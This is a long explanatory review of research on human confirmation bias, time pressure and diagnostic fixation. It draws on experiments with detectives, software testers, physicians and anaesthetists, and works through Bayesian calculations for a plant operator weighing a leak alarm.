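In the third study, researchers recorded the brain activity of 25 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's faint magnetic fields. They trained a computer program on recordings from the first burst to recognise whether a person was about to answer left or right, then used its output to track which way people were leaning during the second burst. After a confident answer, this output moved readily towards the true direction if the new dots agreed with the answer, but barely moved if they contradicted it.

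Stating a choice may be enough to change how people use later evidence. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed two experiments in which people estimated an average from evidence that came in two halves. Ten people judged the average direction of moving dots, and 20 judged the average of 16 numbers. Between the halves, participants either made a choice, such as whether the numbers so far averaged more or less than 50, or just pressed a button. They learned which to do only after the first half, so the instruction could not have affected how they watched it.

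After making a choice, people gave more weight to the first half of the evidence in their final estimate, whereas after only pressing a button they gave more weight to the second half. Their estimates were about equally accurate in both cases because the extra weight on early evidence roughly made up for the lost weight on late evidence. Accuracy would suffer if an operator's early evidence were an ambiguous alarm and the later evidence a more reliable pressure gauge.

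The choice reduced the influence of all later evidence, including evidence that agreed with it. This general loss differs from selective weighting, which affects contrary evidence more. Talluri and colleagues found that people with a larger general loss also tended to favour agreeing evidence more strongly. They tested 30 people in all, so the size of that relationship is uncertain.

### Registered by the brain but little used

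Contrary evidence might have less influence because the brain registers it less precisely, or because the brain makes less use of what it registers. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) tested these two explanations in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*. They showed 30 people a rapid series of 12 small discs, scattered around a hidden central position that participants had to estimate at the end. After six discs, participants either said whether the centre lay to the left or right of a line, or received a hint about which side it was on, which they knew would be right 75% of the time.

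The next two discs had more influence on the final estimate if they fell on the side the person had chosen. A hint had a similar but weaker effect, even though hints were right more often than people's own choices (67% against 59%) in the trials used for this comparison.

The researchers then used MEG recordings from 29 of the participants to study the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to process where things are. Activity there revealed no less about the positions of contrary discs than about those of agreeing ones. But less of that information went into the person's final estimate when the disc was contrary. The brain seems to have registered the contrary discs accurately and then made less use of them.

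The first of these results is a finding of no difference, and the statistical support for it was weak after people's own choices. If anything, the brain activity revealed slightly more about contrary discs. The effect on the estimates was also brief. It was no longer detectable by the third disc, and two discs took about a third of a second. An operator can stay attached to an explanation for many minutes, and nobody knows whether that works in the same way.

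If it does, eye tracking could show that the operator looked at the pressure gauge, and perhaps even read it correctly, but not that the reading affected their judgement. Park and colleagues argue that people could learn to use this information because the brain still holds it, but they did not test whether training or incentives would help.

### How a conclusion changes the reading of the evidence

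These experiments presented one kind of evidence at a time. In real cases people have to combine many kinds, and a leading conclusion can change how they interpret each one. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, call this coherence-based reasoning. On their account, the mind represents a problem as a network of propositions, in which compatible propositions strengthen each other and conflicting ones weaken each other. Influence runs both ways along every link, so the evidence affects the conclusion and the conclusion also affects how people judge the evidence. The network settles when the propositions fit together as well as they can.

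The measure of that agreement is a sum over all linked pairs of propositions. Each pair contributes the product of the two propositions' strengths and the weight of their link, which is positive if the propositions fit and negative if they conflict.

In a much simplified version of the alarm case, the operator considers three propositions: the sensor is faulty, the pipe is leaking, and the falling pressure is a sign of a leak. The second and third fit together (+1), and both conflict with the first (−1). Each proposition has a strength of +1 if the operator accepts it and −1 if the operator rejects it.

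| What the operator believes | Sensor is faulty | Pipe is leaking | Pressure is a sign of a leak | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blames the sensor but trusts the gauge | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Blames the sensor and explains the gauge away | +1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Accepts that there is a leak | −1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |

The first state is uncomfortable, and the operator can leave it by no longer trusting the gauge or by dropping the sensor explanation. Both options are equally coherent, and the formula does not account for which belief is true. The outcome depends on how firmly the operator initially holds each belief. An operator who is already fairly sure of the sensor explanation, and has only a vague idea of what the pressure should be doing, will tend to find a reason to discount the gauge.

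The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that ask for the same judgements twice. In a 1999 study by Holyoak and Simon, people judged six separate points, such as whether a statement was true and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. They later judged the same points again as the disputed issues in a libel case. Their initial opinions on five of the six points barely correlated with their eventual verdict (0.14 or less). After they reached a verdict, their opinions on all six correlated with it at between 0.52 and 0.69. Their views on unrelated points had shifted to match the verdict, and most people were very confident in it.

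In another experiment, people judged a man accused of stealing from his employer. He had recently paid off a debt and said the cash came from his sister, who ran a flower shop. When the researchers added DNA evidence against him, people found the eyewitness who had identified him more reliable. This was reasonable, since the DNA made it more likely that the witness had picked the right man. But people also changed their minds about whether the flower trade usually deals in cash, which has nothing to do with the DNA.

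People do not seem to notice these shifts. When asked to recall their original ratings, participants gave figures close to their new ones, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. An operator who has come to believe that the pump was behaving erratically may sincerely remember thinking so all along.

Simon and Read also apply the account to a well-known experiment from 1979 by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side judged the study that agreed with it to be better done, and each came away more convinced than before. A computer simulation of a coherence-seeking network reproduced this pattern. But the modellers choose which propositions to link and how strongly, so a good match shows only that such a process could produce the behaviour. (Whether it is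 always wrong to be harder on surprising evidence is a separate question.)

### Guesses about a blurred picture

A first guess may even affect whether people recognise what is in front of them. In 1964, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed adults blurred pictures of common objects that slowly came into focus. The more blurred a picture was at the start, the clearer it had to become before people could name it. In another experiment, some people watched pictures sharpen from very blurred to moderately blurred, while others watched the reverse. Both groups saw the same range of images, but those who watched the pictures sharpen recognised far fewer objects. The usual explanation is that their early wrong guesses made the objects harder to recognise.

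This is close to the operator's situation, in which the picture also starts out blurred and gradually clears. Later work, including *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, cites the experiment as showing that early errors interfere with later recognition. But *Perception as hypothesis testing* (1978) found no impairment when it scored accuracy differently, and concluded that there was "no real evidence" that ambiguous early views do harm.

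Another early study, *The Role of Cognitive Factors in the Recognition of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli*, raised doubts about whether early guessing hinders recognition. People who made many early guesses about blurred slides were more likely to recognise them early than people who made few. However, the frequent guessers also tended to be good at seeing a whole in scattered parts, which could explain their success. Someone who makes many guesses also may not be attached to any of them, and the harm, if there is any, could come from settling on one.

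### Giving the pressure gauge half its weight

We can't tell from these experiments how heavily a plant operator would discount an unwelcome reading, but we can calculate how much discounting would matter. In the alarm example, the odds start at 3 to 1 for a faulty sensor (A). Falling pressure has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 8, so it should lower the probability of A from 75% to 27%.

Suppose the operator reads the gauge correctly but gives the reading half its proper weight. Likelihood ratios multiply, so two half-weight readings should have the same effect as one full reading when multiplied together. Half weight therefore means taking the square root of the ratio:

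3 × √(1/8) ≈ 3 × 0.354 ≈ 1.06

Odds of 1.06 to 1 are a probability of about 51%. The operator has looked at the right instrument, understood it and become much less sure, but A is still slightly ahead. If the operator acts on whichever explanation is likelier, the decision does not change, and the line keeps running. (An operator who took the cost of each mistake into account might well shut it down at 51%.)

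With a milder bias that gave the reading 80% of its proper weight, the probability of A would fall to 36%, and the operator would correctly suspect a leak. A would remain the more likely explanation only if the reading got less than about 53% of its proper weight. If the initial belief in A were stronger, less discounting would be enough to preserve it.

It also matters whether the operator discounts all readings or only unwelcome ones. If every reading gets half weight, the operator learns slowly in both directions, and steady pressure raises A to 86% instead of 93%. If only falling pressure gets half weight, A ends up at 93% after a steady reading and 51% after a falling one. Given the chances of each reading, that averages out at 82%, although the operator began at 75%. This operator can expect to become more confident just by looking at the gauge, whereas weighing the evidence fairly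 would leave the average at 75%.

More evidence can still correct the mistake. If the operator sees a second, independent sign of a leak that is as strong as the first, and again gives it half the weight it deserves, the probability they assign to A falls to 27%, where the first reading alone should have put it. But the second check takes time, and a real leak becomes dangerous within minutes.

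## Does time pressure make the bias stronger?

A deadline can do harm just by leaving no time for that second check. The operator would then keep the line running because they lacked evidence, even if they were no more biased than someone with an hour to spare. Many psychologists suspect that hurry also makes people cling to a first explanation despite contrary evidence they have already seen. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

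### Seizing and freezing

The best-known theory concerns the need for closure, the desire for a definite answer rather than uncertainty. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, treat it as both a lasting trait that is stronger in some people and a state that a situation can bring on. They trace its effects to urgency, the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, and permanence, the inclination to keep that answer as long as possible. Urgency leads people to seize on early information, and permanence leads them to freeze on the answer they reach.

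A deadline should strengthen both tendencies, because people find an open question harder to tolerate when they have little time left to answer it. If the theory is right, an operator with five minutes to act will blame the sensor sooner than an unhurried one, and will be slower to give up that explanation when the pressure falls.

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested an early version of the idea in three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 women training as teachers. The experiments covered primacy (letting early information about someone count for more than later information), ethnic stereotyping, and anchoring on a number. The researchers varied time pressure and how much people feared having their judgement evaluated and found wrong. They predicted that time pressure would strengthen all three effects and that fear of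 evaluation would weaken them. They also expected time pressure to matter more when people feared evaluation, presumably because people with no reason to be careful will settle on a judgement early anyway.

*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, a 1985 follow-up, presents its results as support for those findings. It reports three more experiments, all of which strongly confirmed its predictions about primacy. One again used time pressure, and also varied how serious the consequences of a mistaken judgement would be for the person being judged.

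None of the three effects is quite confirmation bias, though. In a typical primacy experiment, people hear good things about a stranger and then bad things, or the reverse. The later information always contradicts the earlier, so we can't tell whether people discounted it because it was contrary or only because it came late.

People can also freeze without a deadline. In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, students who had just taken a long final exam showed stronger primacy effects than students who were not tired. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held students accountable for their impressions. Tired students could evidently use the later information when they had a reason to, which fits the theory's claim that freezing depends partly on motivation. A rushed operator at the end of a night shift might therefore cling to the sensor explanation because of fatigue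 rather than time pressure.

### Other ways a deadline could act

People under time pressure may start with fewer explanations. In *The impact of individual differences on investigative hypothesis generation under time pressure*, Kim, Alison and Christiansen (2020) gave 133 Korean detectives simulated cases and asked for hypotheses that might explain them. They told 66 of the detectives, but not the other 67, that they would be working under time pressure. Both groups had the same amount of time. The detectives who were told about time pressure produced fewer hypotheses, and poorer ones by standards that expert detectives had set.

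Since the time allowed was equal, the loss came from feeling hurried rather than from having less time. The "urgent" labels on Plonski's maps raised stress in the same way. Detectives who by temperament are seldom in a hurry lost less in both number and quality. Those with a low need for closure lost less in number, and the most experienced lost least in quality.

Having fewer hypotheses matters because people ask more diagnostic questions when they have a specific alternative in mind. An operator who never thinks of a leak has no reason to ask what the gauge would read during a leak. But the detectives had no favoured suspect to defend and no later evidence to judge, so the experiment shows only how time pressure could lead to confirmation bias.

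People may also take in fewer cues when they hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) summarises research in which the stress of a deadline narrowed people's attention, strained their working memory and led them to use less of the available information. It adds that people who start from an anchor may stop adjusting sooner when time is short.

Older research suggests why the adjustment suffers first. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) had people watch someone behave anxiously in a situation that would make most people anxious. Observers with nothing else to do allowed for the situation when they judged the person's character, but observers who were also performing a mental task did not. The same happened when people listened to someone read out a political speech that the reader had been constrained to write. Gilbert and colleagues concluded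 that people form an impression easily and correct it with more effort, and that distraction disrupts the correction. They varied mental load, not time, but a deadline could plausibly cut the correction short too.

### Time to argue back

People can also discount contrary evidence because they examine it more closely. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer scrutinising arguments that went against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker than arguments they agreed with. Finding fault with an argument takes time, so if the bias mainly works this way, a deadline should weaken it. For example, an operator may not have time to remember that the pump has been erratic all week and use that as a reason to dismiss the contrary evidence.

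Some results suggest that time pressure can weaken the bias. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which people were less willing to continue a troubled software project when it was under high time pressure. The review also describes an experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith in which people choosing software to buy searched for information best when they were short of time and also had to explain their choice in writing. In the pathology experiment reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), time pressure weakened the bias.

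The theories therefore differ even on whether time pressure strengthens or weakens the bias. Which one applies may depend on whether a person dismisses contrary evidence by ignoring it, which is quick, or by arguing against it, which takes longer.

### Detectives and witnesses

Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag studied the question with working criminal investigators in Sweden. Their research includes separate studies of need for closure as a trait and of imposed time pressure, though later papers often cite it as showing that time pressure increases confirmation bias. Ask brought the studies together in his doctoral thesis (2006).

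The trait study involved no time pressure. Ask and Granhag gave 50 investigators and 68 students one of two hypotheses about a homicide, then showed them all the same evidence. As predicted, the students interpreted the evidence in line with the hypothesis they were given. The investigators interpreted it as incriminating under both hypotheses.

The investigators may still have been biased. The experiment could detect bias only as a difference between the two groups, and investigators who habitually presume guilt would show no difference if a short briefing didn't change that habit. Their habit might be a stronger bias than the students'.

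Investigators who scored high on need for closure were more likely than low scorers to notice exonerating information when it supported their hypothesis, and less likely to notice it when it contradicted their hypothesis. This fits the theory's prediction, but the effects were modest. High and low scorers may also differ in other ways, so comparing them is poor evidence of how a deadline would affect any one person.

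In the other study, 49 investigators read the preliminary findings of a homicide case and rated, among other things, how likely the suspect was to be guilty. They then read a witness statement that either supported or contradicted the suspect's guilt, and rated the case again. The researchers put some of them under time pressure by telling them that time was limited, urging them to work faster and announcing when five minutes remained. Ask's summary of the thesis also describes these groups as having a high or low need for closure, which here refers to the time pressure rather than a personality score.

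The unhurried investigators changed their view of the case to fit the witness, while the hurried ones kept their original view whatever the witness said. This is the clearest evidence in the literature that time pressure makes people more likely to keep a first judgement, and it comes from experienced professionals. But the hurried investigators resisted supporting statements as well as contrary ones, which looks more like the general loss of sensitivity that Talluri and colleagues found after a choice than like selective weighting.

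The study did find that investigators weighed evidence selectively. They rated the witness's statement as less reliable when it contradicted the hypothesis, although the witness's background and view of events were the same in both versions. This result was for the investigators as a whole, and time pressure did not cause it.

People can also stop responding to new evidence for reasons other than a lack of time, and anger may be one. In another of Ask's studies, 61 police officers recalled an event from their work that had made them either angry or sad, then rated a suspect's probable guilt in an assault case on a nine-point scale. The sad officers' average rating was 7.36 if a neighbour's statement incriminated the suspect and 5.40 if it pointed to someone else. The angry officers' averages were 6.71 and 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. The study had no group in a neutral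 mood, so anger may have made officers less responsive to the statement, or sadness may have made them more so.

### Testing what the specification says

Early research on software testers found no effect of time pressure on confirmation bias, but later research did. Testers work from a specification, a document that describes what a program should do. If it says that a telephone field accepts digits, a tester can run a consistent test by entering digits, or an inconsistent test by entering something the document never mentions, such as a plus sign. Researchers in this field consider testers biased when they heavily favor consistent tests.

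The original experiment took place at the University of Oulu in Finland, with master's students who had little experience of testing. They designed tests for a music application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. Half had 30 minutes, with repeated reminders of the time left, and half had 60 minutes without reminders. In a pilot, the task had taken 45 minutes on average. As intended, the shorter deadline made students feel more time pressure, with a median rating of 83 on a 100-point scale in the 30-minute group and 55 in the 60-minute group.

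The analysis covered 21 students in each group. All of them favoured consistent tests, even though their lecturers had encouraged them to think of inconsistent ones. But this preference was no stronger in the hurried group, and on average it was slightly weaker. The unhurried group produced 197 tests and the hurried group produced 174, and nearly all of the extra tests were consistent.

The measure of bias may have hidden an effect, however. The researchers counted 18 possible consistent tests and 50 possible inconsistent ones, and scored each student by the share of the first that they wrote minus the share of the second:

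bias = consistent tests written ÷ 18 − inconsistent tests written ÷ 50

Suppose a student writes six consistent tests and five inconsistent ones. The bias score is 0.33 − 0.10, or 0.23. If the student had time to write twice as many of each, the score would be 0.67 − 0.20, or 0.47. The score doubles even though the proportion of consistent tests stays the same. More time therefore tends to raise the score, which would make it harder to find that time pressure increases bias.

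Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated the experiment three times, twice at outside sites, and pooled the results with those from Oulu. The pooled data showed that time pressure significantly increased the testers' bias. This supersedes the original null result, which *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* still cited a year later as evidence against an effect. But results differed between sites, and none of the site characteristics that Salman and colleagues examined explained why.

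It is also debatable how much of this preference is bias. A consistent test is a positive test, and a faulty program can fail it. A tester with only 30 minutes might sensibly check first that the program meets its specification. The operator's situation is different, because nobody has asked the operator to confirm that the sensor is faulty.

### A minute to read the case

Monick and Zhang (2025), in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, gave emergency physicians in Philadelphia a written case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. One version opened with familiar clues such as "hemoptysis" and recent surgery. The other contained the same facts in plainer words ("blood-tinged sputum") and scattered them through the text. Some physicians had no time limit for reading, while others had a 62-second countdown. All then listed their three most likely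 diagnoses.

Of 39 physicians, 32 listed an embolism. The suggestive wording clearly affected whether they did, but the countdown had no statistically significant effect (P = 0.09). Among those 32, physicians under the countdown were more likely to put embolism first. The odds ratio was 13, but with so few physicians the true figure could plausibly be from 1.4 to 121. The wording had an effect of similar size.

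The study is often relevant to the wrong question. Embolism was the diagnosis that the case was written to suggest, so a physician who followed the suggestive wording got the intended answer, and hurry seems to have made people more decisive about it. Nor did the physicians have to commit to a diagnosis and then face evidence against it. To learn whether hurry makes people more suggestible, one would compare the effect of the wording with and without the countdown. With about ten physicians in each of the four groups, only an enormous difference would show up. (A second case, of a different lung disease, could not help, because only 9% of physicians named the disease.)

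Monick and Zhang also cite two earlier studies in which doctors told to work as fast as possible were as accurate as doctors told to be thorough. They suggest that results vary with how difficult the cases are, how strict the time limit is and how experienced the doctors are.

### Answering fast, then thinking again

Researchers can also study time pressure by asking the same person the same question twice. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed Americans real and fabricated news headlines and asked whether each described something that had happened. In the main experiment, one group first had to answer within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and no dots to remember. A comparison group answered once, with no time limit.

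When people reconsidered their quick answers, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones, so thinking longer made them more accurate. People were more likely to believe headlines that suited their own party, and this partisan gap was the same size in their quick and considered answers. On this evidence, haste did not make people more partisan.

An analysis the researchers had not planned compared the comparison group's answers with the other group's quick ones. Haste reduced belief in true headlines that were politically unwelcome but not in those that were welcome, so the hurried group was more partisan about true headlines. Comparing each person's quick and considered answers may have missed this because the quick answer influenced the considered one.

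There is some evidence that giving a quick first answer made people's later judgments less accurate. On politically unwelcome headlines, people who gave a quick answer and then reconsidered were still less accurate than people who had never given a quick answer. A preliminary experiment found a similar difference for politically neutral headlines, but not for welcome ones. The time limit and the memory task were over by the time people reconsidered, so the difference may have come from the answer they had already given.

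This matters for the operator, who may decide in the first few seconds that the sensor is at fault and then find there are ten minutes to spare. If a hasty commitment persists after the time pressure ends, the extra time will not fully undo it. However, the effect was small, and the task was to judge a headline, with no new evidence in between.

### An experiment about typefaces

Papers on time pressure often cite a 2013 study by Hernandez and Preston, although time pressure was not its main subject. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, the study showed that a clock timer notably increased confirmation bias in legal judgements.

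In two experiments reported in the master's thesis *Disfluency disrupts the confirmation bias*, Hernandez (2013) found that people supported their own side less after reading counter-arguments in a hard-to-read typeface. This held for political views they already had and for an opinion of a defendant that the experimenter had induced. Hernandez attributes this to difficult type slowing readers down and making them think more carefully.

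The researchers combined hard-to-read type with several mental loads, including a time limit for reaching a verdict. Under the time limit, hard-to-read type no longer reduced the bias, but this doesn't show that time pressure makes the bias itself stronger. The benefit of hard-to-read type may also not be reliable, since *The Effect of Confirmation Bias and Perceptual Disfluency on Juror Decision-Making* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, failed to reproduce it with mock jurors.

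### The results side by side

| Study | What the experimenters varied | Result under pressure | Did the bias grow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kruglanski and Freund | Time pressure and fear of evaluation | More primacy, stereotyping and anchoring | These related effects did |
| Ask, witness study | Time limit and urging to hurry | Beliefs did not respond to a witness | People held on to first views, but ignored support as well |
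| Kim and colleagues | Warning of time pressure, with equal time | Fewer and poorer hypotheses | Not measured |
| Salman and colleagues | Shorter time and reminders (at Oulu) | Stronger preference for consistent tests | Yes when pooled, no at Oulu |
| Monick and Zhang | 62-second limit on reading | Embolism ranked first more often | Too few physicians to tell |
| Bago and colleagues | Seven-second limit plus a memory task | More belief in false headlines | Not within individuals; between groups, for true headlines only |
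| Hernandez and Preston | Difficult type, with or without mental load | Difficult type stopped helping | Not a test of time pressure alone |

The studies in the table support the claim that hurried people stay with a first judgement more strongly than the claim that they favour evidence for it. Only the software experiments both measured a preference for confirming over disconfirming material and found that time pressure increased it. In those experiments, the "hypothesis" was a document the testers were supposed to check.

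### Less accurate or more biased?

Suppose the operator reads the pressure gauge at every alarm and then chooses the likelier explanation. They will be right 87.5% of the time, and will miss the 20% of leaks in which the pressure stays steady. Now suppose a deadline lets them read the gauge at only half of the alarms. At the other half they blame the sensor, because without a reading a sensor fault is likelier than a leak. Their accuracy drops to 81%, and they miss 60% of leaks.

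The operator also ends up blaming the sensor at 86% of alarms instead of 72.5%. They give every reading its full weight and skip the gauge only when time runs out, but an observer might well conclude that the deadline had strengthened their confirmation bias.

Time pressure could therefore lead to more errors or fewer changes of mind without increasing the bias. Showing people only contrary evidence can't rule this out because, as the earlier calculation showed, an operator who discounts every gauge reading and one who discounts only unwelcome readings can respond identically to falling pressure and differ only when the pressure is steady.

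To test whether a deadline strengthens the bias or makes people use less evidence of any kind, an experiment could randomly assign people a first interpretation and ask how confident they are in it. It would then show some of them supporting evidence and others contrary evidence of equal strength, with or without a deadline, and ask again. The bias has grown if the deadline mainly reduces people's response to contrary evidence, whereas a reduced response to both kinds means they are using less of the evidence overall. A test of selective search would also have to give everyone the same number of checks, because hurried people will look at fewer items of every kind.

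Ask and Granhag's witness study came close to this design, and investigators under time pressure seemed to respond less to both supporting and contradicting evidence. But the study had only 49 investigators, and answering the question requires comparing how much a deadline reduces the response to supporting evidence with how much it reduces the response to contradicting evidence. Estimating the difference between these two effects as precisely as a single effect takes about four times as many people, if the groups are the same size and responses vary equally within them.

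The experiment would also need to separate being short of time from feeling hurried. Kim's detectives felt hurried but had as much time as their colleagues. The testers in Oulu had less time and more reminders, and Bago's participants had both a deadline and a memory task. Giving people either five minutes or fifty, and telling half of each group to hurry, would show which of the two affects the bias.

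## How do trained experts get stuck on a wrong diagnosis?

Most people in the experiments described so far were judging unfamiliar material, which may have made them easier to mislead. Doctors practise diagnosis for years, and researchers can check their diagnoses against the confirmed disease.

### A misleading clue in a written case

A 45-year-old lawyer has pain in his upper abdomen. He had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago and hasn't been checked recently for a recurrence. He also has a history of heavy drinking, his liver feels irregular and his blood tests are abnormal. He has cirrhosis, but his cancer history makes it tempting to diagnose a recurrence.

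Al Essa and colleagues gave 12 cases of this kind to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each case had three versions, with the distracting finding near the beginning, near the end or left out. Each student saw all 12 cases once, four in each version. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on successive screens, and students moved on when they were ready.

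The researchers measured reading time to learn how the distraction causes errors, because two different processes could produce the same wrong answers. If students accept the diagnosis it suggests and stop considering others, which is called premature closure, they should spend less time on the case. If it gives them a second hypothesis that competes with the right one, they should spend more time deciding between the two.

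| Distracting finding | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Answers that matched the distraction | Reading time per word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 seconds |

An early distraction cut reading time by 11%, which fits premature closure and counts against competition as the main explanation. The largest drop, 16%, was on the physical examination screen, which described the lawyer's irregular liver. A late distraction had no reliable effect on reading time.

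The instructions may have enlarged the effect. Students were told that "the first impression is often correct" and were asked to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible. They also scored only 0.27 without distraction, so many probably didn't know the diseases well. A student who can't think of another diagnosis that fits has little reason to read on carefully.

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, questions whether the extra errors show bias. A history of cancer makes a recurrence more likely, so a computer applying Bayes' rule would also move towards the distracting diagnosis. The order of the facts would not affect the computer's answer, but it had little effect on the students' accuracy either, and the gap between 0.11 and 0.17 could be chance. That leaves the faster reading as the main evidence that students stopped considering other diagnoses early.

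Speed is a poor warning sign in an individual case, though. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) reports an experiment with residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. They took 115 seconds on average to give the wrong diagnosis that the experimenters had tried to suggest, the same as when they were right. Other wrong diagnoses took 136 seconds. But the attempt to bias the residents largely failed, so they gave the suggested wrong diagnosis only 28 times.

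### When doctors choose what to find out

*Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses* (Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students who could choose which facts they received. They read about a 65-year-old man who had taken an overdose of sleeping pills and said he was often sad and close to tears. They had to decide whether he had severe depression or Alzheimer's disease. As the researchers had intended, 97% of the psychiatrists chose depression.

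Participants could then ask for up to 12 more pieces of information, one at a time. They chose from short summaries, six for each diagnosis, that made the two diagnoses look equally well supported. The full texts strongly favoured Alzheimer's disease, the correct diagnosis.

The students in Munich who defended alternative medicine had mostly asked for supporting information, but the psychiatrists, on average, asked for more contrary items (4.6) than supporting ones (3.8). Only ten of the 75 psychiatrists (13%) asked for more support than opposition. Seven of those ten (70%) ended with the wrong diagnosis, compared with 15 of the 32 (47%) who asked for equal numbers and nine of the 33 (27%) who asked for more contrary items. The mistake would have affected treatment, because 93% of the psychiatrists who settled on Alzheimer's recommended a drug for dementia, while none of those who stayed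 with depression did.

The psychiatrists chose how to search, so the way they searched may not have caused their errors. A psychiatrist who was already confident that the diagnosis was depression might look for supporting evidence and also be hard to persuade otherwise.

Even if one-sided searching caused errors, it could explain only a few of them. If the ten one-sided searchers had been as accurate as those who mostly looked for contrary evidence, they would have made about three errors instead of seven, and the total would have fallen from 31 to 27. The other 24 mistaken psychiatrists asked for at least as much contrary as supporting information. Some may have read too little, since people who requested six items or fewer were less accurate. Others may have read the contrary evidence and given it too little weight, as people did in the laboratory experiments on weighting.

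Real patients rarely come with just two possible diagnoses. Hausmann, Zulian and colleagues (2016), in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, followed 11 residents through 55 cases in a Zurich emergency department and found that they considered an average of 3.2 diagnoses per patient. One resident treating a feverish 18-year-old first suspected a stomach or lung infection, added a blood vessel problem after hearing that the patient's limbs had been cold, and then ruled out everything except the stomach infection. The study excluded patients in immediate danger, so these doctors usually had time to wait for test results.

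### Fixation in a changing situation

In a crisis, the patient's condition changes while the doctor is working, partly because of what the doctor does. *Behind Human Error* points out that the first assessment in a fixation error is usually reasonable given the early evidence. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily overestimate how obvious the later contrary evidence was.

In 1990, De Keyser and Woods described three forms of fixation. In the most recognisable, "this and nothing else", people repeat the same action or recheck the same data, often aware that it isn't working. An operator responding to a leak alarm, for example, might reset the detector again and again. In "everything but that", people jump between many explanations but never consider the correct one. The operator might blame the sensor, the wiring and the pump, but never a leak. In "everything is O.K.", people explain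 away signs of a problem, and the operator might treat the alarm as a nuisance.

Garden-path problems encourage fixation because strong early cues suggest a plausible wrong answer, while weaker cues later suggest the right one. A method of diagnosis that works on most problems will fail on these. *Behind Human Error* therefore attributes the failure to a poor match between the problem and the method, not to a bias in the method itself. But it also notes that many alarms are false, and that someone whose attention jumps to every new signal may never form a coherent picture.

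People can sometimes deal with a crisis without a diagnosis. The book describes a heart-surgery patient whose blood pressure fell because he or she was accidentally receiving a drug that lowers it. The team gave the right drugs to raise the pressure without knowing why it had fallen. They noticed the bag of the pressure-lowering drug only when they went to hang another bag beside it.

### Thirty-nine anaesthetists and a blocked tube

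In other emergencies, treating the symptoms is not enough. *Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003) reports a study of anaesthesia residents in simulated emergencies, and *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes one of the simulations in detail. In a fully staffed operating room, each of 39 residents took over the care of a computer-controlled mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Soon her blood oxygen began to fall because too little air was reaching her lungs.

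Asthma, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could each have caused the problem, but some of the evidence contradicted each of them. Only mucus partly blocking the breathing tube fitted everything. Treating any of the other conditions would bring no lasting improvement. Rudolph tracked what the doctors said about their diagnoses, treatments and tests, went through the video with them afterwards, and sorted them into four groups:

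| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabonding | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of doctors | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Solved the breathing problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Diagnoses considered | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

(The last three rows are averages.)

The fixated doctors considered nearly four diagnoses each but kept returning to their favourite, and repeated the same step instead of moving on to steps that could have ruled it out. The largest group, the "diagnostic vagabonds", considered more diagnoses than anyone else but jumped from one to the next without testing any properly. The adaptive doctors considered slightly fewer diagnoses and took more than twice as many steps to treat or test each one.

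Rudolph sorted the doctors into groups by their behaviour, which partly explains why the groups behaved differently. The more informative finding is that every doctor who solved the problem was in the adaptive group. However, one scenario with 39 residents can't show how common each pattern is in real operating rooms.

A misleading start does not always trap people. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance* (2025), doctors received either a misleading or a non-misleading handover before a simulated anaesthetic emergency. The misleading handover made no difference to how long they took to reach the correct diagnosis.

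### How one diagnosis holds back the others

*The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) uses a computer model to explain how doctors facing the same emergency could fail in opposite ways. The 2008 version describes how the model works. The simulated doctor always has a leading diagnosis, whose plausibility starts at 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1. Three processes then run at the same time.

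The first is acting, in which the doctor works through the tests and treatments for the leading diagnosis, such as passing something down the breathing tube to see whether it is blocked. Each step takes time and produces cues that support the diagnosis if it is right and count against it if it is wrong. At first there are too few cues to have much effect.

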